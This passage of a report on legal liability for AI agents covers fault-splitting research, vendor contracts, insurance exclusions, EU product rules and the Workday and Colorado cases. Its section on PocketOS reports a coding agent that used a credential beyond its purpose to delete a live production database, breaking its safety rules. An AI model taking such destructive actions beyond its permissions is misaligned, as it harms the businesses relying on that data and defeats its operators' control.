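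A traveler with a $300 loss could not pay for a search on that scale. Lawyers take on cases like these because they hope to represent thousands of people at once.

### Dividing the fault

A customer who proves that the software caused her loss can still recover less than the full amount if a court finds her partly at fault. Most American states reduce the damages by her share of the fault, a rule called comparative negligence. A customer with a $100,000 loss and 10% of the fault would recover $90,000. Many of these states also award her nothing once her share reaches a cutoff, often 50%. Maryland and a few other states keep an older rule, contributory negligence, under which any fault can leave her with nothing.

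These rules matter little if the travel company breaks its contract by refusing a valid refund, but more if a customer sues over careless advice and the company replies that she should have read the policy.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested how people divide fault when one of the possible culprits is an AI system. They recruited 199 people in the United States to act as jurors. Each participant judged two of four invented cases in which someone accidentally suffered a $100,000 loss:

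- A fan used AI and other software to imitate an influencer's voice, and a scammer played one of the recordings to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped.
- A man with kidney disease followed a friend's AI-written diet plan and the friend's own advice to fast, and ended up in the hospital.
- An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced long passages for strangers, and the author lost a book deal.
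- A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix a slow website, and it deleted the records of another business on the same server.

Nguyen and colleagues call the company that supplies the AI the "deployer" and the person who gives it a task the "user." In their terms, the vendor would be the deployer at the refund desk, and the user could be the travel company or one of its clerks.

In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the AI company, the user and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear legal fault, and participants divided the fault again among the other three. In the last phase, participants learned some of the rules that convert fault into damages, and a live calculator showed them how much each defendant might owe as they changed the percentages.

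Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both of their cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. Participants did this most often when the AI company had contributed to the harm. They gave the AI some fault in 40% of answers about the leaked novel and 37% about the deleted records, but in only 16% about the fake kidnapping and 10% about the diet.

Three participants initially divided the fault for the leaked novel identically, giving 10% to the author, 40% to the AI company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. They disagreed once they could no longer assign fault to the AI.

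| | Author | AI company | Editor | Damages the author can claim | Amount collected if the editor has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The dollar amounts assume comparative negligence, with each defendant paying only for its own share. The first participant moved the AI's 15% to the company that supplied it. The second raised the three remaining shares proportionally. The third more than doubled the author's share and reduced the AI company's, although nothing about the case had changed.

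In the experiment, 97 answers gave the AI some fault. When the AI was removed, participants moved fault to the victim alone in 23 of these answers, to the user alone in 31, and to both in 17, for a total of 71.

This count includes people like the second participant, who kept the relative shares the same. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also compared each answer with a proportional increase, leaving out two answers that had put all the fault on the AI. On this measure, fault moved to the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers. This lower figure is better evidence that people treat victims or users more harshly, because the higher one rests on the assumption that the AI company should take all of the AI's fault.

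A shift of losses toward the user is less worrying for the refund desk's customers, because the user, the travel company, can probably pay. The victim's share rose in 40 of the 97 answers, but in only 13 of the 95 after the proportional adjustment.

A small shift in fault can still eliminate the victim's compensation. Under contributory negligence, the author in the table would get nothing from any of the three participants, because even 10% of the fault bars recovery. If a juror first assigned a customer no fault and then moved five points from the AI to her, her damages would fall from $100,000 to nothing. Under a 50% bar, the third participant's 15-point increase would raise a customer's fault from 40% to 55%, and her damages would fall from $60,000 to nothing.

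Few participants lowered a victim's share of fault enough for her to be paid once they understood the rule, though jurors might be expected to. Among participants who learned about a rule with a cutoff, 10 of 258 answers crossed it, nine of them in the victim's favor. Among those who learned only about rules without a cutoff, 3 of 131 did. One participant reduced a victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before. That reduction would have been just enough for the victim to be paid if she had been a customer like the traveler. Many answers were too far from a cutoff to provide a good test, especially for contributory negligence.

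The experiment is a limited guide to real trials. Participants worked alone instead of deliberating as a jury, and they read one-paragraph cases without hearing witnesses or lawyers. All had college degrees. The researchers wrote every case so that the victim shared some of the blame, whereas many customers seeking refunds will have done nothing wrong.

The study also had no comparison group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still an option, so some shifts may have occurred because participants changed their minds, not because the AI was removed. In court, jurors would not normally assign a percentage of fault to the AI, and a good lawyer might persuade them that the company behind it should answer for what the AI did.

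### Collecting alone or as a group

A court award is worth little if the defendant can't pay. In the third participant's version of the novel case, the author can claim $75,000 but collects only $30,000 if the editor has no money. Joint and several liability would let the author collect the full $75,000 from the AI company. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that rule when companies and users are careless with AI, but they note that it wouldn't help when fault shifts only to the victim.

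For smaller losses, the effort of claiming is often the bigger obstacle. Suppose a traveler has a 60% chance of recovering $300 and needs ten hours to prepare the claim. If she values her time at $20 an hour, she would use $200 worth of her time for an expected return of $180, so it makes sense for her to give up even though she would probably win.

AI agents could make it easier for customers to claim as a group. In the earlier example, an agent misread the rule on missed connections and wrongly refused 4,000 refunds, which cost customers $1.2 million. If 5% of the customers claimed separately, the company would pay $60,000. If one lawsuit recovered everything and the lawyers kept a third, customers would receive $800,000. The company would also have a much stronger reason to test its agent.

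Uniform mistakes help customers because a court can answer the main question once for everyone. When many employees make the decisions, a company can argue that each case was different. UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of current and former employees had been involved in decisions to end coverage for patients the lawsuit might include. The travel company would find that argument harder to make if one agent had applied the same wrong rule to every customer.

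Good records also help customers recover losses. Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026) describes patients who could not sue as a group because they had no reliable way to identify who had received the care in question. Their expert had to guess from billing data why doctors had ordered certain tests. A log of the refund agent's decisions could identify all 4,000 customers if the company kept it and a court ordered its release.

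But customers harmed by the same mistake cannot always bring a claim together. Becker's *Cigna beats class-action bid alleging it overcharged for medical equipment* describes a case in which a judge refused to let customers proceed as a group because Cigna's conduct might have been allowed under some health plans and not others. The refund desk's customers could face the same problem if they had bought tickets under many different fare rules.

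The UnitedHealth plaintiffs have proposed a measure of damages that may avoid some of these differences. They argue in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that customers overpaid for insurance because of the company's alleged misconduct. This would let them seek part of the premium for everyone, including people whose claims the insurer never denied. The court has not yet decided whether they can sue as a group.

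Many companies' terms also send disputes to private arbitration, often one customer at a time. Nguyen and colleagues cite a federal court's 2024 decision to pause a lawsuit against Microsoft, which runs the Bing chatbot, for arbitration. If the travel company has similar terms, its customers may be unable to combine their claims even with a complete log.

Whether customers get paid also depends on how a settlement distributes the money. If the company has to use its log to send $200 to each of the 4,000 customers, even those who never noticed the mistake get paid. If customers have to fill out a form first, many may never collect.

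## How vendor contracts and insurance divide the loss

When the refund agent's mistakes cost the travel company money, the company can try to recover it from the vendor or an insurer. How much the company recovers depends mostly on contracts it signed before anyone knew what would go wrong.

If the vendor built the refund agent on another company's AI model, the vendor is the "customer" in the model company's terms, and the travel company has a separate contract with the vendor. A vendor that can recover little from the model company has good reason to limit what the travel company can recover from it.

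### The standard terms

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide its AI models to business customers "as is", with no promise that the output is "accurate, complete or error-free". The customer must decide whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first, and must warn its own users to check factual statements before relying on them. The Munich ruling against Google suggests that such a warning may not protect the travel company when an answer is wrong.

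OpenAI promises slightly more. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, it warrants that its services will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation", meaning its own descriptions of the product. That would help a customer if an advertised feature didn't work, but probably not if the agent misread a refund policy, because OpenAI doesn't guarantee accuracy and makes customers "solely responsible" for how they use the output.

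OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make customers responsible for what agents do and share on their behalf. Customers decide what access and instructions to give an agent. They also have to set limits, review what the agent does and take up any payment errors with the bank or payment provider.

Even if a customer can show that the vendor broke a promise, the contract may exclude its loss. Both companies exclude "consequential" and "indirect" losses, which broadly means harm that follows from the customer's particular circumstances rather than directly from the failure. Anthropic's exclusions include lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data, as well as the cost of buying a substitute service. The law firm Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) points out that faulty agents are likely to cause these losses. One of its examples, published in February, is a coding agent that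 deletes a database, as one did at PocketOS ten weeks later.

The liability cap then limits what the customer can recover for any loss the contract doesn't exclude. Anthropic and OpenAI both set the cap at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. The *Terms of Service* for Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, set it at six months of payments or $100, whichever is greater. For products still in testing, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* lower the cap to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less, and OpenAI accepts no liability. A company may therefore have the least protection when it uses the newest agent features.

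OpenAI's liability cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct. OpenAI kept those exceptions in the January 2026 version of its terms, according to *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic's terms exempt only indemnities from its cap, which applies only as far as the law allows.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims. Both companies will defend business customers against claims that their AI infringed someone's intellectual property. OpenAI withdraws its protection for output if, for example, the customer switched off safety filters or altered the output. Neither company promises to cover a claim from a traveler who got bad refund advice or a hotel that lost a booking.

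The customer's indemnity can be broader than the vendor's. OpenAI's business customers agree to cover third-party claims related to "Customer Applications", the products they build on its models. If a traveler sued OpenAI over the refund agent, the business that built the agent might have to pay OpenAI's legal fees and any damages, unless a law voids the promise. The liability cap would not limit these payments, because it doesn't apply to indemnities. Anthropic's customers agree to a narrower indemnity, which covers claims related to the data they provide or to uses that break Anthropic's rules.

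Finally, the customer has to make sure its use of the AI is legal. Anthropic promises to follow the laws on providing its services, and the customer promises to follow the laws on using them. If the refund agent missed a legal deadline for paying refunds, the travel company would probably be the one that broke the law. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, holds customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, even if they didn't authorize it, unless AWS's own breach of contract caused it.

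Clifford Chance sees a contradiction, because the supplier largely controls how the agent behaves within the customer's settings, but the customer takes the blame if the agent breaks the law. Many older technology contracts also give the customer no right to see the agent's logs or to get the supplier's help with an investigation. A travel company with such a contract might have to explain a batch of refusals to a regulator without being able to find out why the agent made them.

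### How common these terms are

Olga Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares AI vendors' contracts with those for online business software in general, using figures from TermScout, a company that rates the fairness of technology contracts.

| Contract term | AI vendors | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
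| Warrants that the product will perform as documented | 17% | 42% |
| Commits the vendor to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

AI vendors generally cap their liability, as most software companies do. They differ more from other software companies in what they promise about the product. A customer whose contract has neither a performance warranty nor a promise of legal compliance may have no broken promise to sue over, however high the cap is.

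These figures may rest on very few contracts. Mack thanks TermScout for access to data from "thousands of IT services agreements" but describes the comparison as based on "a sampling of contracts", without saying how many AI contracts it included or how they were chosen. All the percentages she reports for AI vendors would fit a sample of just 24, though also many larger samples. With 24 contracts, the gap between 88% and 81% would be one or two contracts. The gap in performance warranties would be about six, which is harder to attribute to chance.

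Mack's article doesn't support the claim, often made, that the 88% figure is the share of AI vendors that cap their liability at one month's fees. She writes that AI vendors frequently set caps below industry norms but gives no figures for the size of the caps, and the standard terms quoted above use six or 12 months' fees.

### What liability insurance covers

Most established businesses carry a general liability policy, which covers claims for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The refund agent could cause all of these. It might assure a traveler with a severe allergy that an airline meal is safe, or tell customers that an honest hotel is a scam. But most of its mistakes would only cost people money, and general liability policies usually don't cover financial loss on its own.

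Insurers can now remove even that limited protection. ISO, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that many US insurers use, and it has published three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal summarizes them from Verisk's descriptions:

| Exclusion | What it removes when the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
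| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under products and completed operations coverage, which is for goods a business has sold and work it has finished |

The exclusions would change little for a traveler who lost $300 to a wrong refusal, because the policy probably didn't cover that loss. They would matter more for a false statement like the one Google's AI made about the German publisher. A smaller company whose agent wrote something similar might have expected its insurer to pay for a lawyer and any damages, but either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 could remove that coverage.

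Nobody seems to know how many policies contain the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use them, and she expects rapid adoption. But asking for permission doesn't oblige an insurer to put the exclusions in any policy. Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, didn't know how many insurers had adopted them.

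An ordinary policy may cover harm from AI simply because it doesn't mention AI, until the insurer adds an exclusion. Insurers have reason to add one because they never priced that risk and have seen a steep rise in AI-related lawsuits. Lam argues that without exclusions, some insurers would refuse to cover the business at all. McMullin thinks competition may keep others from adding exclusions, because a policy that excludes AI is hard to sell to companies that use AI for everything.

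The travel company would more likely be covered by errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims that a business's mistakes cost someone money. But the insurer Berkley has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for these policies and for policies that protect company directors. The exclusion applies to any use of AI, and even to a failure to spot AI-generated content from someone else. A company could therefore lose its cover for an employee's mistake because the employee had relied on a supplier's AI-written document.

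Some insurers may instead charge extra to cover AI, as McMullin expects, and a few specialized policies already exist. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering one, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. That would suit a company whose refund agent became less accurate after a model update. It might not help if the agent had misread the rule on missed connections from the start and the assessment hadn't caught the error. Buyers also need to check whether a policy covers their own losses or only claims made by others.

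### A $2 million mistake

Suppose the refund agent starts matching customers to the wrong bank accounts and sends 5,000 refunds of $400 each to strangers. That $2 million is lost, and the travel company still owes the refunds, so it pays the right customers another $2 million. Its contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, which are $120,000.

The cap limits what the company can recover from the vendor to $120,000, or 6% of its loss, and the company could easily get nothing. If the vendor supplied the agent as is, the company first has to find a promise that the vendor broke, and the vendor may then argue that the loss is consequential. The company's best hope of getting past the cap is to prove gross negligence, if the contract has an exception for it, for example by showing that the vendor knew about the account mix-up for weeks and warned no one.

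The general liability insurer pays nothing, because nobody was hurt or defamed and no property was damaged. Errors and omissions insurance may not help either, because it covers claims by others rather than the company's own loss, and the customers have little to claim for now that they have their refunds. The table shows the most the vendor would have to pay under the original contract and with two possible improvements. The first is a cap of three years' fees. The second is a policy covering the company's own losses from AI mistakes, which pays up to $1 million after the company bears the first $100,000.

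| Who pays | Standard cap, no other cover | Cap of three years' fees | Standard cap and a $1 million policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | $120,000 | $360,000 | $120,000 |
| General liability insurer | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Other insurer | – | – | $1,000,000 |
| Travel company | $1,880,000 | $1,640,000 | $880,000 |

The travel company would still bear 82% of the loss if the cap were tripled. When the loss comes from an overpayment rather than a wrong refusal, the company has nobody to pass it to, so its position is closer to that of a small subcontractor than a lead firm.

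A cap also weakens the vendor's incentive to take precautions, much as a lack of assets weakens a contractor's. Suppose a $20,000 test would cut the yearly chance of this mistake from 5% to 2%. That would reduce the expected loss by $60,000, but with the cap the vendor would save only $3,600 in expected payments. The travel company would save the other $56,400, so it would pay for the test if it knew the test existed and could check that the vendor had run it.

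As with a specialist contractor, the problem is smaller if one precaution protects many customers. A vendor with six similar customers would save $21,600 by running the test, so it would have a reason to run it even with the cap. It would also want to keep their business. The cap therefore does the most harm when the fault depends on one customer's data or refund rules, because the vendor can't spread the cost of finding it across customers.

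### The PocketOS deletion

Three suppliers were involved when a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database in nine seconds. Cursor provided the agent, Anthropic provided the Claude Opus 4.6 model it ran on, and Railway, a cloud platform, hosted the data. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to April 24, 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day, while the data was still missing.

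That Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that no longer had any record of their bookings. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, so every newer booking was missing. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS also contacted lawyers.

The agent had used a credential that Crane created to manage web addresses. He had not realized that it could also delete databases, and he blamed Railway for not warning him. He also blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that didn't stop the agent. His post quotes a "confession" in which the agent lists the safety rules it broke. An AI model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of the cause, but Railway agrees about the main events.

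A few days later, Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway had recovered all the data, and ABC News's Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that Crane confirmed this. Customers who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older software connection that the agent used deleted it immediately. Railway has since added the same delay there. Abdelwahab writes that narrower credentials were available but accepts that Railway's design didn't make the right choice obvious.

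| Party | Costs described in the accounts |
|---|---|
| PocketOS | More than 30 hours of disruption, time spent rebuilding bookings, contact with lawyers |
| Car rental businesses | A Saturday without recent records, emergency work by hand |
| Railway | Recovering the data and changing how deletions work |
| Cursor and Anthropic | None |

Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions compensation. The parties may have agreed on some later or kept it private. The recovery made any lawsuit less valuable, since the remaining harm was mostly lost time and annoyed customers.

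The suppliers' standard terms suggest that PocketOS would have struggled to recover much if the data had been lost for good. Under Cursor's terms, users take on "all risks" of letting it run code without approval, including data loss. A customer paying $200 a month could recover at most $1,200. Schneider (2025) reports in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* that in June 2025 Cursor also added wording that makes users bear the risks of relying on its suggestions.

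Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) makes customers responsible for backing up their own data. PocketOS may have had different contracts with Railway and Cursor, and Crane's post does not make clear whether PocketOS had turned on Cursor's automatic mode. PocketOS used Anthropic's model through Cursor, so it probably had no contract with Anthropic covering this work.

The rental businesses had not chosen the agent or the cloud platform, and Crane writes that they "had no idea any of it was possible". Their natural claim was against PocketOS, a small company that might not have been able to pay if many of them had lost three months of bookings. If PocketOS's terms resemble its suppliers', the businesses might have recovered only part of their subscription fees anyway.

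PocketOS could have protected itself by keeping a recent backup elsewhere, but Railway could protect every customer at once by delaying deletions, and it made that change within days. Contracts like Railway's enterprise agreement make the customer bear the cost of lost data even when the supplier could prevent the loss cheaply. Railway was still held accountable to some extent, because it explained what happened and fixed its system, though it made no known payment. That response was probably due more to a public post that drew millions of views than to the contract.

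### Why vendors limit what they pay

A vendor that sells the same agent to many businesses often doesn't know what each of them does with it. It might have 200 customers that each pay $120,000 a year. Most use the agent to draft emails, but ten let it send payments, and each of those ten has a 5% yearly chance of a $2 million loss. Without a cap on its liability, the vendor should expect to pay $1 million a year in damages. If it can't tell which customers are which, it has to charge all 200 an extra $5,000 a year, and the businesses drafting emails pay for a risk they don't create. If it could identify the ten, it would have to charge each of them an extra $100,000.

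The losses could also come all at once. If one fault hit all ten payment users in the same year, the vendor would owe $20 million out of total revenue of $24 million. Caps would let the vendor survive such a year. Anthropic's terms call its limits "an essential basis of the bargain", and Cursor's terms state that it would not offer the service without them. Mack reports that vendors argue AI systems behave too unpredictably for a rigid warranty of performance.

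Vendors have a limited view of their customers, partly by design. Anthropic has no access to the data of customers who use most of its models through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, and many businesses insist on this privacy. For certain models, however, Anthropic may keep and review what these customers submit, at least for safety purposes. A vendor can also do as an insurer would and ask whether a customer's agent will handle payments, then charge more for a higher liability cap.

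The customer also controls much of the risk. The travel company could have limited the agent to $50,000 of refunds a day and had a clerk confirm each morning that the money had gone to the right people. That would have stopped the $2 million mistake on the first day, with a loss of $50,000. If the vendor had to pay for everything, the company would have less reason to take these precautions.

These are good arguments for some limit on what vendors pay, but they are less convincing as a defense of a limit equal to the fees. A vendor that charges a low fee may have taken on little risk, but its agent could still do a lot of damage. The customer's daily limit also doesn't address faults that only the vendor could have found, unless the customer happens to catch their effects.

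Clifford Chance advises that customers paying substantial sums can probably negotiate better terms than the standard ones. They might get higher caps, wider indemnities and access to the agent's logs, while buyers of off-the-shelf tools may not be able to negotiate at all. Cursor's standard terms don't apply to companies that have signed a separate master agreement with it. Clifford Chance expects standard terms to improve as more companies adopt agents, as it says happened with online software.

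A version of Anthropic's terms for US government buyers, published by the reseller Carahsoft, locks in some of the rules in force when the order began, while ordinary customers have to accept most changes 30 days after Anthropic posts them. Some buyers therefore get different terms, but this isn't evidence that they get a higher liability cap. Negotiated contracts are mostly private, so it is hard to tell how often large buyers obtain a higher cap.

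A travel company that spends $120,000 a year probably can't negotiate much with a large vendor. It may do better with a smaller vendor that wants its business, although that vendor might not have $2 million to pay, even if the contract requires it. For companies with weak contracts, Clifford Chance recommends limiting what the agent can do without a person's approval.

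## When the vendor must pay the injured person directly

The liability cap in the travel company's contract with the vendor limits only what the vendor owes the travel company. A contract generally binds only the parties to it, and a traveler never agreed to the cap, so she can ask for her full loss if she has her own claim against the vendor.

The vendor can still pass the cost back to the travel company if their contract includes an indemnity for such claims. But the indemnity is worth little if the travel company is bankrupt, which is also when the traveler most needs someone else to sue.

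Her main difficulty is finding legal grounds to sue the vendor. She bought nothing from it, so she usually can't sue for breach of contract. She could rely on the vendor's contract with the travel company only if the two companies meant to give customers rights under it, which vendors' terms often rule out. Otherwise she has to show that the vendor carelessly broke a duty it owed her, that it supplied a defective product, or that a statute makes it liable for decisions it makes on another company's behalf.

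In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held Buick liable for carelessness after a wooden wheel collapsed and Donald MacPherson was hurt. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer, but a reasonable inspection by Buick could have found the bad wood. A refund agent built on another company's AI model has a similar chain of suppliers. But MacPherson was physically injured, and courts are much more reluctant to make a company pay a stranger for purely financial loss, partly because one mistake can lose money for a huge number of people. If a traveler sued the vendor for carelessness over a lost $300, the claim would probably fail on that ground alone.

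### Software as a product in Europe

Europe's new rules make it much easier to sue a software vendor over a defective product, but not to sue for a refund. Lawyers disagreed about whether the old rules, which dated from 1985, covered software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet.

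According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. An AI refund agent first supplied in 2025 will generally stay under the old rules even if it harms someone in 2028, although a big enough update could make it count as a new product.

The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can consider that software may keep learning after its release, and how it interacts with other products. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. That defense fails if the defect came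 from a later update under the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

An injured person would also find it easier to prove a claim than the patients in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, who could not get the program's source code. Under the directive, a person with a plausible case can ask the court to order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the vendor doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively hard to prove. The vendor can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

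No contract term can reduce what the vendor owes the injured person under these rules. The vendor also can't lower her damages by proving that the travel company contributed to the harm. If several companies are liable, she can collect her full damages from any one of them, including the supplier of a defective component, which might be the AI model's developer. The travel company would count as a manufacturer if it presented the agent as its own product or substantially modified it without the vendor's involvement.

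These rights are strong, but they cover only individuals' losses from death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, and destruction or corruption of data not used for work. The directive's preamble rules out claims for purely financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy alone.

| What the refund agent does | Main loss | Does the directive cover it? |
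|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refuses a refund | The traveler loses $300 | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Cancels a hotel's bookings | The hotel loses income | No, because the loss is a business's and purely financial |
| Deletes the travel company's records | Staff rebuild the bookings | No, because the data is used for work |
| Deletes holiday photos stored in a traveler's account | The traveler pays to recover them | Probably, if a defect caused the deletion |
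| Tells a traveler with an allergy that a meal is safe | Hospital bills and lost wages | Possibly |

The allergy case is the hardest because the preamble also states that information is not a product. An Austrian newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. In 2021 the EU's highest court held, under the old rules, that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A vendor could argue that its agent's answer about the meal is also just information. The traveler could reply that a newspaper is a printed object that carries somebody's advice, while the software itself produces the agent's answer. The traveler's argument seems stronger, but courts have yet to decide the question.

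Almost none of the refund desk's $600,000 in yearly losses would qualify, because bank charges, higher fares and hours on the phone are neither injuries nor damaged property. A company could move all 200,000 decisions from clerks to an agent without giving its customers a product claim for the usual mistakes.

A second European proposal might have helped people with other kinds of loss. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for lawsuits under each country's own fault rules. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement. The withdrawal probably made little difference to refund customers, because the proposal still required fault and left each country to decide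 whether financial losses count, and a refund agent would be unlikely to qualify as high-risk. European customers therefore still depend mainly on their contract with the travel company.

### Workday as the employer's agent

In the United States, the most closely watched attempt to hold an AI vendor directly liable concerns discrimination, which the European directive does not cover. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers that had turned him down. His suit, filed in federal court in California, alleges that Workday's tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

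Workday replied that it was a software vendor, while the federal discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies. Mobley's answer relies on the definition of an employer, which includes an employer's agents in all three federal statutes cited in *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026). Mobley argues that if employers hand Workday the job of rejecting applicants, Workday is doing an employer's work and has to follow the laws that apply to employers.

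The supposed agent here is Workday itself and not its software, so the theory avoids the objection that software can't be a legal agent.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the agent theory to go forward. She found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to Workday their traditional role of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. She also dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, according to Midpage's summary of the order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The remaining claims concern disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages one group even if nobody intended it to.

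The plausibility standard is easy to meet. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing describes a motion to dismiss as a legal "So what?", in which the defendant argues that the plaintiff would have no case even if every allegation were true. Workday lost that argument on the agent theory, but Mobley still has to prove his allegations.

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or older whom employers had turned down through Workday's platform. Each applicant has to opt in. Mobley's separate request to represent a class was still undecided when Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* described the case. One lawsuit against the vendor can include people who applied to many employers. Most of these applicants would never have sued an employer on their own.

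The ruling of June 22, 2026, goes further on the vendor's own responsibility. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that three more plaintiffs had joined the case and added claims under California's discrimination law. Lin rejected Workday's argument that its liability as an agent under that law depended on its customers' liability. She cited a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that makes an agent directly liable for regulated activities it carries out on an employer's behalf. An applicant should therefore be able to win against Workday without first winning against an employer.

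Lin also let the California claims cover applicants who live elsewhere, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. That could affect other vendors, since many AI companies are based in the state. She dismissed one plaintiff's new race claim and struck out a theory that Workday was liable as a direct employer, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

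As of that ruling, the court had not decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone or whether Workday was its customers' agent. The plaintiffs argue that the software could discriminate without using age or disability directly, by relying on clues such as a gap in employment for medical leave, which would screen out people who had been ill. Workday can still contest that and try to show that the employers made the decisions themselves, much as UnitedHealth contends that its staff did.

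The agent theory would close a gap in liability. Suppose a vendor secretly designed its tool to reject everyone over 50. The employers using it did not intend to discriminate, so applicants could sue them only over the tool's effects. If the vendor were neither an employer nor an agent, the only company that intended to discriminate might not be liable under these laws. Private lawsuits have also become more important since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to end their disparate impact inquiries, as Law360 notes.

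The theory is hard to apply to refunds. It works because Congress and California included agents in their definitions of an employer. A traveler would need a law that included agents in its definition of a travel company, and a law on refund deadlines may well not do that.

### Colorado's division of fault

If both the vendor and the deploying firm can be liable for the same decision, a court has to divide the loss between them. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* sets rules for doing so in discrimination cases. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

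The law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It doesn't cover refunds for canceled trips, but it would apply if the travel company used an AI agent to rank applicants for its refund desk in Colorado. The law calls the travel company the "deployer". The "developer" is broadly the vendor, because the term includes anyone who sells or licenses such a tool.

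The act replaces a stricter 2024 law that never took effect. Dupree and Bates (2026), in *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, list the requirements it dropped, including mandatory impact assessments and a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The remaining duties mostly concern information. Vendors must document a tool's intended uses and known limits. Firms must tell people that they use one, explain an unfavorable decision within 30 days and offer human review where commercially reasonable. Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties.

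A rejected applicant can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and the new rules on fault apply. The court must divide fault between the vendor and the firm according to their relative responsibility. The vendor is liable only if its tool materially influenced the decision and the firm used it in a way that the vendor "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". If the travel company bought a tool for sorting customer complaints and used it to rank applicants, the vendor would not be liable under this provision.

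A vendor might try to exploit this limit by putting "not for hiring decisions" in the manual while its sales staff promote the tool to recruiters. The word "or" in the statute should make that difficult, because marketing alone appears to be enough. The company behind the underlying AI model is better protected, because a company that supplies a component without actually knowing it has become part of a covered tool doesn't count as a developer.

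The act also voids any contract term that shifts one company's liability for its own discrimination to the other. Without that ban, a large vendor could accept 60% of the fault in court and then collect the money from the travel company under a standard indemnity. An exception lets a firm indemnify a vendor for uses the vendor never intended, if the vendor supplied the required documentation. Both companies can still buy insurance.

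The act is less clear about liability caps. Suppose the travel company pays a whole judgment and asks the vendor for its share, but the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees. The act does not affect other commercial terms, but its ban also covers terms that have "the effect of" an indemnity. A court could reasonably decide that a cap this low has that effect.

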